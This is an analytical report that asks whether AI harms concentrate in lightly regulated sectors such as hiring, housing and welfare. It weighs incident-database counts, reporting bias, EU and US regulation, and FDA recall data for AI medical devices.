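# Do AI harms concentrate in lightly regulated sectors? Evidence from health, driving, lending, hiring, housing and welfare

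## What the question means and how it can be tested

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems and simpler automated scoring tools are now used in decisions about medical treatment, driving, lending, hiring, housing and welfare. An AI incident is an event in which such a system allegedly causes harm or nearly does. Volunteers and public bodies record these incidents in databases, mostly from news coverage, and researchers use the databases to argue about where regulators should focus. Governments already regulate the six fields unevenly. Makers of diagnostic devices usually have to satisfy a regulator before selling them, while companies can usually sell software that ranks job applicants without permission.

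Many people expect AI to do the most damage where a single mistake can end a life or a livelihood. European law is based on that expectation. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act*, an official summary of the bloc's AI law, has the heading "Higher risk, stricter rules".

The strongest form of the rival claim is that, when two AI uses do similar jobs at similar stakes, the one under lighter rules harms people more often per use because its rules are lighter. On this view, approval before launch keeps out the worst systems, compulsory reports reveal failures, and inspectors withdraw systems that do not work. Developers can avoid these checks through regulatory arbitrage, which means designing, labelling or relocating a product so that weaker rules apply to it. Oxford Law Blogs (2019) gives tax shelters and shadow banking as older examples.

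A weak version of the claim, that most incidents come from lightly regulated uses, is close to trivial. The European Commission puts the vast majority of AI systems in the EU in the lowest risk class, where the AI law adds no rules. Because there are so many of these systems, they could produce most incidents even if regulation did no good.

### Stakes and regulation are separate scales

A use of AI is high-stakes if one wrong output can cause someone to lose their life, health, liberty, income or home. How closely anyone checks the system is a separate question, so there are four possible combinations of high or low stakes with close or light checking.

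| | Heavily regulated | Lightly regulated |
|---|---|---|
| **High stakes** | AI software in a medical device | CV-sorting software for recruitment |
| **Low stakes** | AI built into a toy, under EU rules due in August 2028 | Email spam filter |

The toy is an imperfect example because the rules have not taken effect yet and a badly made toy can injure a child. Better examples for that cell are hard to find because legislators seldom set up approval schemes for trivial products. Examples for the upper right cell are easy to find. A wrongly rejected job application costs someone income, and a wrongly stopped benefit can leave someone unable to pay rent, yet most hiring and welfare software does not go through the checks that apply to medical devices.

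The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Regulating AI in the UK* (2023) comes closest to stating the claim's premise. The institute, a British research body, found "limited overlap" between the fields where the UK had built up oversight and those where AI poses significant risks. Finance and pharmaceuticals had well-resourced regulators, while recruitment and benefits administration had no dedicated regulator with clear overall responsibility. Even within regulated sectors, the institute found, recruitment is not comprehensively monitored. A bank's lending model may therefore be subject to strong supervision while its CV filter is subject to almost none, so a test of the claim should classify each use of AI rather than each sector.

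The institute also commissioned the law firm AWO to work through three imagined cases of unintended harm: software that manages shifts at work, biometric analysis in a mortgage application, and a government chatbot that advises people applying for benefits. AWO rated how likely a regulator was to prevent the harm in each case. It rated the mortgage case "medium", because the Financial Conduct Authority focuses on one sector and has strong enforcement powers, the shift software "unlikely", and the benefits chatbot "very unlikely". Benefits applicants still had a practical route to redress after the event, through a departmental complaints scheme and the Parliamentary Ombudsman, whereas workers mostly depended on tribunals and civil claims. These ratings are lawyers' judgments about hypothetical cases and don't draw on harm data. They support the premise that checks differ at comparable stakes,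 but don't show whether the difference leads to harm.

The mismatch between rules and stakes also makes a test possible. If legislators had matched the two exactly, the high-stakes uses would be the heavily regulated ones, and nobody could tell whether stakes or rules explained the pattern of harm.

### Three checks, on paper and in force

A heavily regulated use faces three checks:

- approval or testing before launch, called premarket review where an authority does the checking;
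- a duty to report failures;
- an authority that inspects the system and can stop it.

A lightly regulated use lacks most of these, even if general laws on discrimination or data protection apply to it. A use that lacks only one falls in between, and putting it in either group would prejudge the result.

The duty to report is the rarest of the three. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) identifies three laws, as of May 2026, that impose this duty specifically for AI: the EU's AI Act, a Californian law and a New York law that starts in 2027. The two state laws cover only a few frontier developers and only events such as catastrophic harm, security breaches or loss of control. None of these laws requires authorities to publish the reports they receive. Where operators do routinely report AI failures in public, it is usually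 because the sector's own regulator requires it, as with crashes of automated vehicles in the United States.

The EU AI Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers by risk. It bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as CV-sorting and credit-scoring software, must be tested, documented and overseen by humans. Limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, are subject only to disclosure requirements, and minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters and video games, have no requirements.

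A tier is based on the law's text, which can be much stricter than practice. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists welfare benefit assessment among the strictly regulated uses, along with hiring software. But the duties for these uses begin only on 2 December 2027, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law published in July 2026, postponed them. Until then, a European CV filter is classified as high-risk, but the act's main checks do not apply to it.

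Federal agencies in the United States have pulled back from enforcing the law on disparate impact, the legal term for a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, according to *Presidential Executive Order Seeks to Eliminate Disparate Impact Liability*, a briefing by the law firm Hinshaw. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give it low priority. The law firm Dorsey (2025) reports that in September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal regulator for job discrimination, instructed its investigators to close every pending charge that rested on it. The lawyers de Kervor and Levine describe two opinions that the Justice Department issued in June 2026. One called the commission's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional, and the other found no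 disparate-impact liability in the main credit discrimination statute. The employment statute remains in force, so a rejected applicant can still sue, but a federal agency is unlikely to take up the case.

The British experience is similar but less abrupt. AWO concluded that the country's data protection and equality regulators lacked the powers, resources and information to enforce general law reliably against AI harms, and had not always used the powers they did have. A fair test therefore has to classify each use of AI by the checks that actually operated when the harm occurred. Otherwise, harm that occurred while a rule was not being enforced would be counted as a failure of regulation.

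### From incident counts to harm rates

The obvious test is to count incidents in each sector and compare. Mengesha and colleagues explain why it fails. A raw count mixes together how much people use a system, how often the system harms them, and how often anyone hears about the harm. Their framework, which borrows from epidemiology, estimates harm and exposure separately before drawing any conclusion. Written as an equation, the problem is this:

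reported incidents = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability

Exposure is how often people encounter the system, measured in miles driven, decisions made or conversations held. The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure. The reporting probability is the chance that a harm enters a public record. A count of harms can be badly misleading, as an example with two invented sectors shows.

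| | Sector A | Sector B |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harm rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harms that occur | 100 | 1,000 |
| Reporting probability | 50% | 2% |
| Reported incidents | 50 | 20 |

Sector B does ten times as much harm as sector A but appears safer because a much smaller share of its harm is reported. With equal exposure, this happens whenever the probability that a harm is reported in B is less than a tenth of the probability in A, which here means below 5%.

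A gap between 50% and 2% can easily arise. Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages between a harm and a database entry. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise AI as the cause, a record has to survive, the record has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition. Because the losses multiply, 53% of harms reach the database if nine in ten pass each stage, but fewer than 2% do if only half pass each stage.

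Regulation changes the odds that a harm enters a database, because one of the three checks is a duty to report. Mengesha and colleagues list harms in regulated sectors among the most likely to be recorded, such as a fatal driverless crash under official investigation. They list slow, diffuse harms in unregulated fields among the least likely, such as a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country whose press does not write in English. If they are right, a raw count is biased against the claim that harms concentrate in lightly regulated sectors, because it makes regulated uses look worse than they are.

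Other biases work in the opposite direction. News-based databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that the method favours acute and legally visible events over gradual ones such as growing dependency. A popular American chatbot faces few of the three checks, yet a shocking reply can make the news within hours. Lightly regulated uses are therefore not necessarily underreported as a group. News-based databases may overcount a chatbot's public failures relative to a welfare algorithm's, while hardly counting its private ones, such as bad replies to people considering self-harm.

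Comparisons between sectors are also complicated because incident counts depend heavily on whether outsiders are in a position to look for failures. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a volunteer-built collection of press reports. The operator's own monitoring had detected only 24 of them (5%), while journalists, users, researchers, regulators and courts had brought the other 456 to light. The paper cautions that operators probably fix many problems without telling anyone, so the 5% reflects the database more than the quality of internal monitoring.

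Disclosure rules can distort even a well-kept record. Mengesha and colleagues studied data breaches in finance using the telecom company Verizon's annual compilation of security incidents. Among large financial organisations, about 87% of recorded incidents in one year and 96% in the next were confirmed breaches. For financial organisations of all sizes, Verizon's figures give 28% and 34%. The shares for large organisations are probably so high because disclosure law makes them investigate and report breaches while failed attacks go unreported, not because nearly every attack succeeds.

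When the reporting probability is unknown, *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends bounds, a method from the economist Charles Manski. The analyst calculates the result under every share of unreported incidents that seems possible and reports the whole range. Suppose an analyst of the two invented sectors knows only the report counts, and believes that at most half of A's harms and at most 98% of B's go unreported. A's true total then lies between 50 and 100, and B's between 20 and 1,000. B could have anywhere from a fifth as many harms as A to twenty times as many, so the analyst cannot tell which sector is worse.

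Accounting for exposure alone, such as miles driven, can also reverse a conclusion. Operators of automated vehicles in the United States reported 537 crashes with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so the rate fell from about 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.4. They rate their confidence as medium because the crash reports are compulsory but the mileage comes from industry figures and extrapolation.

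That example compares one technology with itself a year later, which is where the method works best. The reporting probability cancels out if the same share of harms is reported in both years, but not when the comparison is between two sectors, which may report very different shares of their harms. Comparing hospitals with insurers, or banks with online lenders, therefore requires direct evidence of exposure and harm for both. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* suggests that the most direct source is audit data from the organisations that run the systems, including logs of errors caught in time. Aviation has kept confidential reports of this kind for years, and health care has less standardised equivalents.

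### What else could explain a difference

Suppose good data did show a lower harm rate under heavier rules. The rules might still not be the cause.

Regulated fields may adopt AI later or give it easier work, so they could look safe because their systems attempt less. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on their earlier list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour or outcomes, such as criminal risk and child maltreatment. Most used decades-old statistical methods, usually regression with a few hand-picked variables. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this mainly to safety concerns, since complex models are hard to test for every condition, and they note that regulation often enforces this caution, as with American supervision of medical devices.

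Older, simpler systems can also cause harm. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reviewed incidents and concluded that the risk of harm so far correlates only weakly with a model's capabilities, and that many harms involve single-purpose systems. Many people can be refused a benefit because of a simple formula, for example. A comparison should therefore match systems on the difficulty of the task and the people affected more than on the sophistication of the software.

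Caution is a hard confounder to remove because regulation may have produced it. If a regulator refuses to approve a system for a difficult diagnosis, the harm avoided and any benefit lost are both real effects of the rule. But the low harm rate among approved systems would then be weak evidence of what approval could do for software used in hiring that keeps doing the same job.

Harms also differ in severity. The vehicle reports above mostly concern property damage, and a tally that adds a dented door to a wrongful eviction has no clear meaning. A fair comparison uses the same outcome on both sides, such as injuries per million miles, or qualified applicants wrongly rejected per thousand. It should also account for what the AI replaced. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a full account would subtract the harm avoided when a system replaces something more dangerous, and a lightly regulated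 tool that replaces a careless human process may do some good on balance.

Malicious use needs separate treatment because it belongs to no sector. Someone who clones a voice to defraud a pensioner, for example, has not deployed AI in banking or health care. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that incidents with no known developer or deployer mostly involved deepfakes, meaning fabricated images, audio or video of real people. When Mumtaz and colleagues excluded malicious misuse and pure misinformation, their sample fell from 1,123 incidents to 568. Counting the excluded incidents as "lightly regulated" would exaggerate how far harm concentrates in such sectors, since approving and inspecting legitimate operators would not have stopped most of the culprits. Exposure is also hard to measure because attackers do not report their attempts. Mengesha and colleagues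 could not classify the trend for either AI-enabled cyberattacks on banks or deepfake scams.

For confounders that nobody has measured, epidemiologists use a summary called the E-value. It states how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away an observed difference entirely. If one group suffers harm at RR times the rate of another, then

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

If the harm rate is twice as high under light regulation, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. To account for the whole gap, a hidden factor such as harder tasks would have to raise the probability of light regulation and the probability of harm each by a factor of at least 3.4. For the tenfold difference between the invented sectors, the E-value is about 19.5, so a large gap is much harder to attribute to a hidden factor than a modest one. However, the formula assumes the measured ratio is accurate and does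 not correct for missing reports.

### What would support the claim, and what would refute it

The fairest test compares two uses of AI that do similar work for similar people and can cause the same kind of harm, but are regulated to different degrees. Supporting the claim would require showing that the more heavily regulated use has a lower harm rate and that the rules lowered it. Evidence that the rules lowered it could come from timing, if harm fell after a rule took effect but did not fall in the less regulated use. It could also come from the mechanism, such as a regulator's test that rejected a faulty system or a compulsory report that led to a recall. Without such evidence, a low rate may only mean that the regulated firms were more careful, or richer, to begin with.

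Equal harm rates across well-matched pairs would refute the claim that AI harms concentrate in lightly regulated sectors, and higher rates on the regulated side would refute it more decisively. A gap that existed before the rules, or one that disappears when only equally hard tasks are compared, would also refute it. Many incidents in a lightly regulated field would not outweigh any of these findings. A string of scandals in a heavily regulated field would not refute the claim if people use those systems a great deal and the law makes every failure public.

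Some pairs will yield no verdict. Mengesha and colleagues give no estimate when the plausible range for a quantity spans more than two orders of magnitude, or when experts cannot agree on a range. They treat the lack of an estimate as a finding, and it is likely to be common for uses in which nobody has to report failures.

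## What public incident databases show by sector

Researchers who compare sectors usually start from three public collections of AI incidents, all of which draw on press coverage. Counting the entries by sector is the quickest way to look for the pattern the claim predicts, which is few harms in health care and finance and many in fields with fewer checks. The counts roughly fit that pattern, but they are also low in real estate, where the claim predicts many harms.

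### How an event becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database has relied on public submissions since 2020, and its editors merge all the reports about one event into a single numbered incident. In mid-November 2026 the newest number on its home page was 1828, though the numbers are labels and may not equal the total. The collection is growing fast. *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) found 721 incidents in it on 1 August 2024, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counted 148 new incident numbers for May, June and July 2026.

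The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly rich countries, uses software to find AI incidents in the news. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Software then checks whether each group describes an incident or a hazard, meaning something that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. In early December 2026 the monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards combined.

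The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository focuses particularly on transparency and accountability. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used 1,478 entries from it in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, while Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) wrote in *RiskNet* that it held over 4,500 reports. These figures don't conflict, because several reports can describe one incident.

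Adding the three totals would mix different definitions of an incident and often count the same event more than once. *Whose Risks Count?* removed OECD entries in which no harm occurred or AI played no part, then merged the duplicates. That left 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD monitor alone.

An event usually has to interest a journalist before it can enter any of these collections. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the AI Incident Database, says that journalists cover only some incidents and that contributors submit only some of that coverage (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*). *Whose Risks Count?* compared 1,901 incidents with the filings that the companies involved had made to the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported only 33 of them.

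Regulation can also add entries to a database when no harm has occurred. Four of the items that the OECD monitor filed under finance on 1 and 2 December 2026 were warnings or forecasts. The Swiss financial regulator and Denmark's central bank had each warned about AI-driven cyberattacks, a British minister had advised people to keep two bank accounts, and a former OpenAI researcher had predicted a collapse in asset prices. Supervisors issue warnings as part of their job, so close supervision can itself add hazards to a sector's count. Anyone using the monitor to compare harms by industry would have to remove the hazards first.

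### The sector labels

CSET, the Georgetown research centre, has labelled part of the AI Incident Database by the sector where each incident occurred. It counts an event as AI harm only if harm to a person, group or other entity can be directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. Two annotators classify each incident independently, and others review their work. The counts below come from the database's *CSETv1 Charts*, and the shares are calculated from them.

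| Sector | All annotated incidents | Incidents meeting CSET's definition of harm | Share of harm labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and communication | 82 | 59 | 34% |
| Transport and storage | 28 | 21 | 12% |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 35 | 19 | 11% |
| Law enforcement | 16 | 14 | 8% |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 20 | 13 | 7% |
| Public administration | 13 | 9 | 5% |
| Health and social work | 15 | 7 | 4% |
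| Education | 15 | 6 | 3% |
| Finance and insurance | 7 | 4 | 2% |
| Real estate | 2 | 1 | under 1% |
| All other categories | 35 | 21 | 12% |
| Total labels | 268 | 174 | |

These are shares of labels, which may differ from shares of incidents. The charts don't show how many incidents CSET annotated, when, or whether one incident can have several sector labels. If every annotated incident has at least one label, CSET annotated at most 268 incidents, equal to about 15% of the incident numbers in use by November 2026.

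The subset is probably weighted towards older cases as well. Booth reports that autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems cited most often before 2023. A collection dominated by those systems would have information, transport and law enforcement near the top, which is roughly what the table shows.

At face value, the table supports the claim. Health and finance, two of the most closely supervised sectors, together account for 11 of the 174 harm labels, while information and communication, the sector that contains online platforms, has 59. But the counts in the lower rows are too small to rank those sectors. If incidents arrive independently and at random, a count of 4 is compatible with a long-run average of about 1 to 10, a count of 7 with about 3 to 14, and a count of 1 with almost 0 to 6. Chance could therefore explain the order of health, finance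 and real estate, but not the gap between any of them and information and communication.

Only 7 of the 15 health incidents met the definition of harm, compared with 59 of 82 in information and communication and 14 of 16 in law enforcement. These counts are consistent with three explanations. Clinicians may have caught more errors in time, as defenders of regulation would expect. It may also be harder to link a sick patient's decline to software than to link a wrongful arrest to a mistaken face match. And many device failures may never become news, since manufacturers report them to the US Food and Drug Administration.

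The labels also describe industries, but a fair test compares uses of AI. Hiring software, for example, has no row of its own because employers in every industry use it.

### Risk tiers, deepfakes and fraud

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a project that catalogues AI risks, publishes the *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to classify every incident in the AI Incident Database by the EU AI Act's risk tiers. These tiers apply to uses of AI. The model places 26% of incidents in the high-risk tier and 5% in the prohibited tier, leaving 69% outside both. In an earlier version of the tracker, the figures were 35%, 3% and 62%.

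The high-risk share of incidents fell from 35% to 26%, but this doesn't mean that high-risk systems became safer, because the number of high-risk incidents may have risen. In the earlier version of the tracker, 426 incidents involving malicious actors made up 35% of the total, so it covered about 1,200 incidents, roughly 425 of them high-risk. If it now covers about 1,800, then 26% is around 470 high-risk incidents. Their share would have fallen because other incidents increased faster. Changes to the classifier, which its developers have revised repeatedly, could also have moved some cases between tiers.

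Deepfakes and scams account for much of that faster growth. Malicious actors caused 35% of all incidents in the earlier version but 57% of those reported in 2025. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 329 of the 426 malicious cases. Systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, and the share of incidents caused on purpose rose every year from 2021 to 2025.

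Atherton told Booth that the rise in incidents was partly a result of closer media scrutiny. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and finds that coverage of some themes has grown relative to the rest, while coverage of others has come and gone or declined. A theme's share can fall because journalists cover it less, even if people suffer as much harm as before.

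Excluding deliberate misuse could change the tier shares substantially. The tracker tags about half of all incidents as intentional. If none of those were high-risk, the high-risk tier would account for 26 of every 50 remaining incidents, or 52%. If high-risk incidents were spread evenly between accidents and deliberate acts, the share would stay at 26%. Deliberate misuse such as fraud could therefore account for most of the roughly two-thirds of incidents that fall outside the sensitive tiers.

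Sector labels also work badly for misuse. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database added a case in which someone altered a video of a Slovenian surgeon, Erik Brecelj, so that he seemed to endorse a supposed parasite remedy called Detoxil Water. The harm concerns health, but no hospital or doctor had used AI. Different annotators could assign the case to health care, advertising or social media.

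The databases also count each incident once, however large or small the harm. Incident 1824 is a romance scam in Taiwan. Prosecutors allege that the ring used voice-changing software and defrauded more than 20,000 people of at least NT$900 million, about US$28 million. Incident 1825 is a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, that swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall, without injuring anyone on board. The bus would be counted under transport, while the scam has no obvious sector.

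Even if misuse were excluded, the tiers would not separate heavily regulated uses from lightly regulated ones, because the high-risk tier includes both a credit-scoring model at a bank supervised by regulators and an employer's CV filter that has no such supervision.

### How far to trust the classifier

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the first version of the tracker's tool. For each incident, a language model read all the collected reports, summarised them and assigned the risk categories. The model rated the severity of harm separately, using only a structured summary, because commentary in the original reports had led to misclassifications. The tool stored a short justification for every decision so that people could trace its mistakes.

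Spot-checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. A few ratings were much further off, sometimes because the original reports lacked detail or were inconsistent. The MIT AI Risk Repository now describes the tool's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to that between two independent experts, but still advises treating the patterns as indicative.

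Neither figure measures accuracy on the EU tiers. Assigning a tier depends on facts that news stories often leave out, such as whether a firm used a general chatbot to rank applicants or only to write job adverts. *Whose Risks Count?* had two language models code the same incidents and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Over three runs, agreement on the type of risk was 0.88 to 0.90, but agreement on which organisation had deployed the system was as low as 0.66. Sector and regulatory status both depend on the deployer, so they are probably harder to code than the type of risk.

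For many recent incidents, no public source identifies the developer of the AI system. Booth reports that the developer was unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023. Atherton explained that when a scam circulates on Facebook, reporters name Meta, but nobody reports which tool the scammers used.

### Low counts in real estate and at work

Regulation could explain the low incident counts in health and finance, but not the low count in real estate. Landlords use software to screen tenants, and a wrong result can deny someone a home, yet most of this software gets few checks before or after launch. If light regulation led to many recorded harms, real estate should have a high count. CSET's annotators gave it two of 268 labels, and only one of those was for an incident that met the definition of harm. The OECD monitor filed an item under real estate on 1 December 2026, but it was a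 forecast about asset prices.

Real estate might have few incidents because landlords use AI less than platforms do, because the software rarely harms anyone, or because rejected tenants seldom learn why and rarely make the news. The same explanations could apply to finance. An analyst who attributes the low count in one sector to regulation and in the other to poor reporting is assuming the conclusion.

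Ledford's study of labour incidents shows how workplace harms can be hard to find in a public database. The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents and searched the news reports for terms such as "hiring", "firing" and "scheduling". The searches matched 126 incidents. After reading the reports, Ledford judged that 57 of these, or 8% of the database, involved AI harming or endangering workers' well-being in the workplace. Some search terms were much more accurate than others. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" concerned labour, compared with 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation", a word that also appears in stories about consumer settlements.

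Labels also depend on how journalists frame a story. Amazon once built a recruiting tool that ranked women lower. Some reports blamed sexist data, while others presented the tool's output as better than human judgment. An annotator who relied on only one of those articles might not have recorded a labour harm.

Under its category for affected workers, the OECD monitor lists 600 American incidents and hazards between January 2023 and August 2024. They were concentrated in arts and entertainment, largely over copyright and the use of performers' likenesses. Ledford points out that the press covered the Hollywood strikes heavily, regardless of how exposed workers in each industry were. Warehouse workers whose shifts are cut by an algorithm usually lack the unions, famous members and public dispute that actors and screenwriters had.

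Ledford concludes that the trackers can't support policy on workers' protection. But the study measures how hard it is to find labour harms already in the databases, and it can't count harms that were never recorded. It therefore gives a reason to distrust low counts for employment, but doesn't show that the true numbers are high.

### Why invented citations are so visible

Court filings have the reverse problem, because the legal system exposes errors that would stay hidden elsewhere. Generative AI sometimes invents legal precedents. If someone cites one in court, the opposing side has a strong motive to look it up, the judge can check it in minutes, and the ruling that follows is usually public. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers who had used ChatGPT submitted at least six decisions that didn't exist. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

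Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis, began collecting such rulings in April 2025. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 2,334 cases as of 23 November 2026. That is more than the highest incident number in the AI Incident Database, which covers every kind of AI failure in every sector. CSET's subset has only eight labels for professional, scientific and technical activities, the category that would normally include law firms.

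Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes rulings in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, along with some in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out fake citations that no court has addressed and would not be expected to include a bad memo that stayed inside a law firm, so it cannot show that legal drafting is the most harmful use of AI. Charlotin told Robert that there were not that many cases, all things considered. Coverage also depends on access to records. The legal data company Vaquill downloaded the file in October 2026 and found that 1,492 of 2,184 cases, or 68%, came from the United States, where court documents are easier to obtain.

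In the same download, people representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American entries and lawyers for 587, which weakens the idea that the cases reflect badly on a licensed profession. The Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn, whom Willison quotes, also found in 2025 that people without lawyers made up the majority, and connected this to the cost of legal representation. Both groups appear in the database because both submit their work to a court. Lawyers also face professional discipline, but no regulator has to approve the drafting tool before they use it, and the court's check comes only after the error.

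A record this consistent is more useful for tracking one use of AI over time. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools. The fourth-quarter count, 117 by late November, is incomplete. If people used AI for more filings during the year and courts remained equally likely to catch invented citations, the rate of invented citations fell faster than the count.

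### Dividing by the number of adopters

Dividing each sector's incident count by how much the sector uses AI is possible, but the result would be very weak evidence about safety. The US Census Bureau asks companies about AI use in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey and publishes the results by sector. Anyone could combine those adoption rates with the number of firms in each sector to calculate incidents per adopting firm.

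CSET's incidents come from a worldwide database and an unknown period, so no single American survey matches them. A business survey also leaves out police forces and government agencies, although law enforcement and public administration account for 23 of the 174 harm labels. More seriously, the number of adopting firms is a poor measure of exposure. A dentist who uses a chatbot to write emails and a search company with billions of users each count as one adopter. An average across all adopting firms describes almost none of them when a few companies account for most recorded incidents. In *Whose Risks Count?*, five companies (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) accounted for 76% of the 1,901 incidents matched to securities filings.

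Information and communication has 59 harm labels and finance has 4, a ratio of about 15 to 1. Differences in exposure and reporting could explain that gap. The underlying harm rates would be the same if people encountered AI five times as often in information and communication as in finance, and each harm there were three times as likely to enter the database. Both multiples seem plausible for search engines and social media compared with software inside a bank. Health has seven times as many harm labels as real estate, but adjusting for exposure and reporting could erase or reverse that difference too.

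## Cleared medical devices compared with hospital and insurer software

Health care had few entries in CSET's sector labels, but that label covers software under two very different sets of rules. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews programs that read scans or guide surgical instruments before companies may sell them. It usually does not review programs that help hospitals pick patients for extra care or help insurers predict how many days of rehabilitation someone needs. A bad output from either kind can harm a patient's health, so the stakes are similar, but the tasks are less comparable. A biopsy can settle whether a program found a real tumour, while no test shows how many more days of care an insurer should have paid for.

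### How the FDA clears an AI device

Nearly all AI devices reach the American market through a procedure called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must be at least as safe and effective as the predicate and must not raise new kinds of safety questions. Devices with no predicate can take the De Novo route, which requires separate evidence of safety and effectiveness. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route. Of the 691 AI devices in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval.

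A 510(k) application does not have to include a trial on patients. Alexander Everhart, a specialist in device regulation, told Reuters that makers of AI devices satisfy the rules by citing earlier products that had no AI (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, republished in Tuoi Tre News, 2026). In orthopaedics, 22.8% of AI devices had no reported clinical testing, according to *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*. Gaps in evidence can also pass down a chain of devices, each cleared by citing an earlier one (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, 2026).

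Once a device is on sale, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain failures. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that manufacturers have to report deaths, serious injuries and any malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days, or five if the company must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. If a fault is serious, the manufacturer usually starts a recall, and the FDA can order one if necessary. A recall may remove the product or only correct it, for example with a software update.

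Cleared devices therefore face all three checks that define a heavily regulated use, although the first is much lighter than for a new drug. The FDA also now has fewer people to carry it out. Current and former staff told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one key unit left or lost their jobs in early 2025, and that some reviewers' workloads had nearly doubled. A government spokesperson replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI as to any other device.

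### Recalls and clinical testing

In November 2024, Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched all 950 AI devices then on the FDA's list to the agency's recall records. They published the results in August 2025 as *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They found 182 recall events involving 60 devices, or 6.3% of those listed. They counted each pairing of a recall number and a device as one event, so a single fault that affected several products could count several times. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of the events.

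Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43.4%) happened within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. Even so, 96.6% of the devices studied got through their first year without a recall. The early timing of the recalls suggests that some faults were present at launch and that the FDA's review missed them.

Lee and colleagues then tested whether devices with no reported clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, adjusting for type of manufacturer, year of clearance and medical specialty. The odds ratio was 2.8 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Because recalls are rare, this means that these devices were a little under three times as likely to be recalled. By the E-value formula, a hidden factor would have to raise both the chance of having no reported validation and the chance of a recall about fivefold to explain the whole association. Raising both about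 2.6-fold would be enough to bring the lower end of the interval down to no effect.

That factor could be hardware. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024, of which manufacturers had recalled 43. Products that combined software with a physical device had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for standalone software. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for this difference. It could explain their result only if products with hardware also lacked validation much more often than standalone software, and neither study reports whether they did.

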